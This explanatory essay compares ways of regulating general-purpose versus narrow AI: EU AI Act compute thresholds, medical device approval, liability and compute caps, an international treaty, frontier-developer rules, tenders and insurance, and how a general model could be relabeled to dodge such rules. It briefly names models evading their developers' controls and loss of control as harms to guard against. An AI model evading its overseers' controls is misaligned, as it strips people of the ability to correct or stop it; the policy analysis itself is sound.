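The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that is easier to apply. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A common estimate for language models is:

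training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens.

What a model can do may matter more than how much computation its training took. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and neither is one that can only forecast weather or play chess. A smaller model would count as general-purpose if it could do a wide range of tasks. Thomson, the legal model, would also count because it kept nearly all of its base model's general abilities.

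Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's usual threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original, and in its *General FAQ* it expects companies to cross that threshold only in exceptional cases. Thomson shows how high the threshold is. Its main legal training used 200 billion tokens, so that stage would exceed a third only if Alibaba had trained the Qwen base on fewer than 600 billion. Developers usually train large language models on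 many trillions of tokens.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. If a base model without systemic risk took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a company that knows this can use 10²⁴ operations for fine-tuning before it becomes a provider. Without that figure or an estimate of it, the limit falls to about 3 × 10²².

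The one-third rule keeps specialisation cheap, but it lets a company make a model less safe without becoming its provider. Medical fine-tuning has had this effect on some models with far less computing than the rule's threshold. The company might still have duties for the finished product, for example if it sold a medical device.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

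The European Parliament also adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus in June. *EU AI Act implementation*, by the AI research project ALFIE, lists delays to some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and tighter restrictions on uses such as intimate deepfakes. None of these changes alters the distinction between narrow and general models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments more cosmetic than real.

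The Act therefore makes general-purpose models somewhat more expensive to supply, but developers that comply can still sell as many general agents as customers will buy.

### Approval for one medical use

Whether medical device law covers a product depends on what the product is for. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration judges that intention partly from labels, advertising and the company's other statements. A company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans needs evidence for that particular use. To sell the same software for finding tumours, it will normally need a new decision from the agency. European law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose.

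Dobbe argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that people can judge safety only for a whole system in the setting where it is used, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. A regulator can check how often software misses strokes in a defined group of patients, but has no comparable way to check everything a chatbot might do in a hospital.

General chatbots mostly fall outside this system. If a developer offers a model for writing, coding and general information and doesn't claim it can diagnose patients, the model is not normally a medical device, even if doctors ask it about patients every day. US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice and it doesn't analyse medical images.

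Approval requirements can put narrow models at a disadvantage, which would weaken the argument that demand for them reduces risks from general agents. A start-up that says its model detects strokes has to pay for evidence and wait for a decision, while a general model may offer an opinion on the same patient without either. Approval gives hospitals a good reason to trust a narrow product, but it also makes narrow products slower and more expensive to bring to market.

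### Liability and compute caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes strict liability for advanced AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Liability would also be joint and several, which means victims could claim full damages from any of the companies responsible, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable.

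An example shows how this could change what developers build:

expected cost = chance of harm × damages × chance that victims win

Suppose a general agent has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and victims could prove carelessness 20% of the time. The developer's expected cost is $4 million under ordinary liability and $20 million under strict liability, if victims always win. If the general agent earns $10 million more than a narrow alternative, the developer would choose the general agent under ordinary liability and the narrow one under strict liability. Buyers wouldn't need to care about safety under strict liability, because the price of a general agent would include more of the expected damage.

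Liability works less well for the worst disasters, since no company can pay out more than it owns. Aguirre therefore wants individuals to face criminal liability in some cases and courts to be able to halt dangerous training or use. He also proposes hard limits on computing, starting at 10²⁷ total operations behind any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second while it runs. Tiered safety standards would allow lighter regulation for systems that lack one of the three dangerous properties.

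The caps would need regular revision. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could use 10²⁷ operations to get performance that would have taken about 16 times as many at the start.

A treaty could apply such limits worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by making training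 more efficient. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a similar ban on training above an agreed amount of computing.

These limits would not apply to small models, so in practice many narrow models would be exempt. For example, two researchers in Seoul trained a weather model in 56 hours on eight chips. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations every second, the training would have used about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, a sixth of the level at which monitoring starts.

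The size limits would apply to a large model even if it were narrow. A speech transcriber trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be outside the EU's general-purpose rules but above the treaty's threshold for a ban. Size limits have the advantage that inspectors can count chips, whereas they would have to test a model to find out how general it is.

Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI, so their agreement would leave existing general agents in place and aim to stop only much more capable ones. They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

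### Rules for frontier developers

Amodei's outline for American legislation has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of progress. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block internal training and use as well as public releases. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

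These principles don't favour narrow products or depend on buyers. This is a considerable advantage in addressing autonomy risk, because the principles cover models that a developer uses only internally, which customers can't influence through what they buy.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal judge.

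David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models in businesses. He is partly right, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in sales would pay half.

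Whether custom models would face those costs depends on how a law counts computing. The October draft treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Few insurers will use that much computing for fine-tuning. But if the law also counted the computing used to train the base model, even a briefly fine-tuned version of a very large model could be classified as a frontier model. American legislators could avoid this by copying the EU's one-third rule.

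Sacks is more convincing when he warns that a fixed threshold will eventually catch start-ups. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, a training run of a given size would cost about a sixth as much after five years. Legislators would need to adjust the threshold or combine it with a test of what models can do. Otherwise, the law could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors, including the makers of domain models.

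Exempting every small or customised model would cause a different problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. The prospects for legislation are also poor for now. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

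### Tenders, insurance and contracts

Buyers can also set their own rules. A public hospital or police force could require in a tender that a system do one job, fail at work outside its field, and not connect to the internet. It could also require the vendor to name the base model and give notice before changing it. Governments have an advantage over a single insurer because many agencies can adopt the same terms, which gives vendors more reason to build a product that meets them.

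A tender binds only the companies that want the contract, so a vendor can sell a restricted agent to the police and an unrestricted one to everyone else.

Insurers could encourage companies to choose restricted systems over general agents by charging lower premiums for them. Suppose a company's general agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a restricted system has a 0.5% chance. The expected annual losses are $20,000 and $5,000, so an insurer could take up to $15,000 off the company's annual premium for choosing the restricted system.

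This incentive is much weaker for catastrophes. If the general agent also had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $100,000 a year. But under a policy capped at $10 million, the insurer would expect to pay only about $10 of that. Insurance is therefore better suited to wrong payments and leaked records than to loss of control.

Contracts that restrict an agent's permissions are the most practical of these measures. But they protect a buyer whether the model is narrow or general, so they give the developer little reason to build a narrower model.

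There is very little evidence that any of these measures has changed what frontier developers build. Amodei argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy their safety practices. His main example is recruitment. He says that when a few candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no example. Even if he is right, this would be evidence that customers can spread safety practices, not that they can persuade developers to build narrower models.

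Thomson Reuters' retraining of Qwen is a small piece of evidence in the other direction. The company changed the model's political answers, but the original model stayed the same for everyone else.

### A general model with an insurance label

The easiest way to evade a rule that favours narrow AI is to market a general model as narrow. For example, a developer could take a frontier model, instruct it to discuss only insurance and sell it as a claims assistant.

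| Rule | Would the new label help? | Another way around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | No. The test applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". | Train a strong model with less than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk. |
| Medical device approval | An insurance label might keep the product outside device law. | Make no medical claims and let doctors use the model anyway. |
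| Aguirre's liability rule | Only if a court accepted the label as proof of narrowness. | Split the agent into several narrow services, though his computing limits would cover connected networks. |
| Treaty limit on training | No. The limit depends on computing power. | Use better algorithms, or train in secret. |
| Amodei's outline | No, if the law defines frontier models by ability or computing. | Develop the model in a country without such a law. |
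| Public tender | Yes, if the agency relies on the vendor's description. | Replace the base model after the agency has tested it. |
| Insurance discount | Yes, if the insurer doesn't test the system. | Give the agent more access after the policy starts. |
| Limits on permissions | No, if other software enforces them. | Persuade an employee to grant access later. |

The EU's rules address this trick most clearly. The developer of a general-purpose model keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product. The developer also can't avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, so instructing the model to talk only about insurance wouldn't be enough.

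Any other rule that gives narrow systems an advantage needs a similar test of ability. Regulators could run the same tests outside the system's field that a careful buyer would run, and the developer could pay for them in exchange for the exemption.

Even a model correctly labeled as narrow can be dangerous. A protein-design program could be misused, yet its narrow scope may exempt it from both the EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the strict liability Aguirre proposes. Governments would need separate rules for that hazard, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders.
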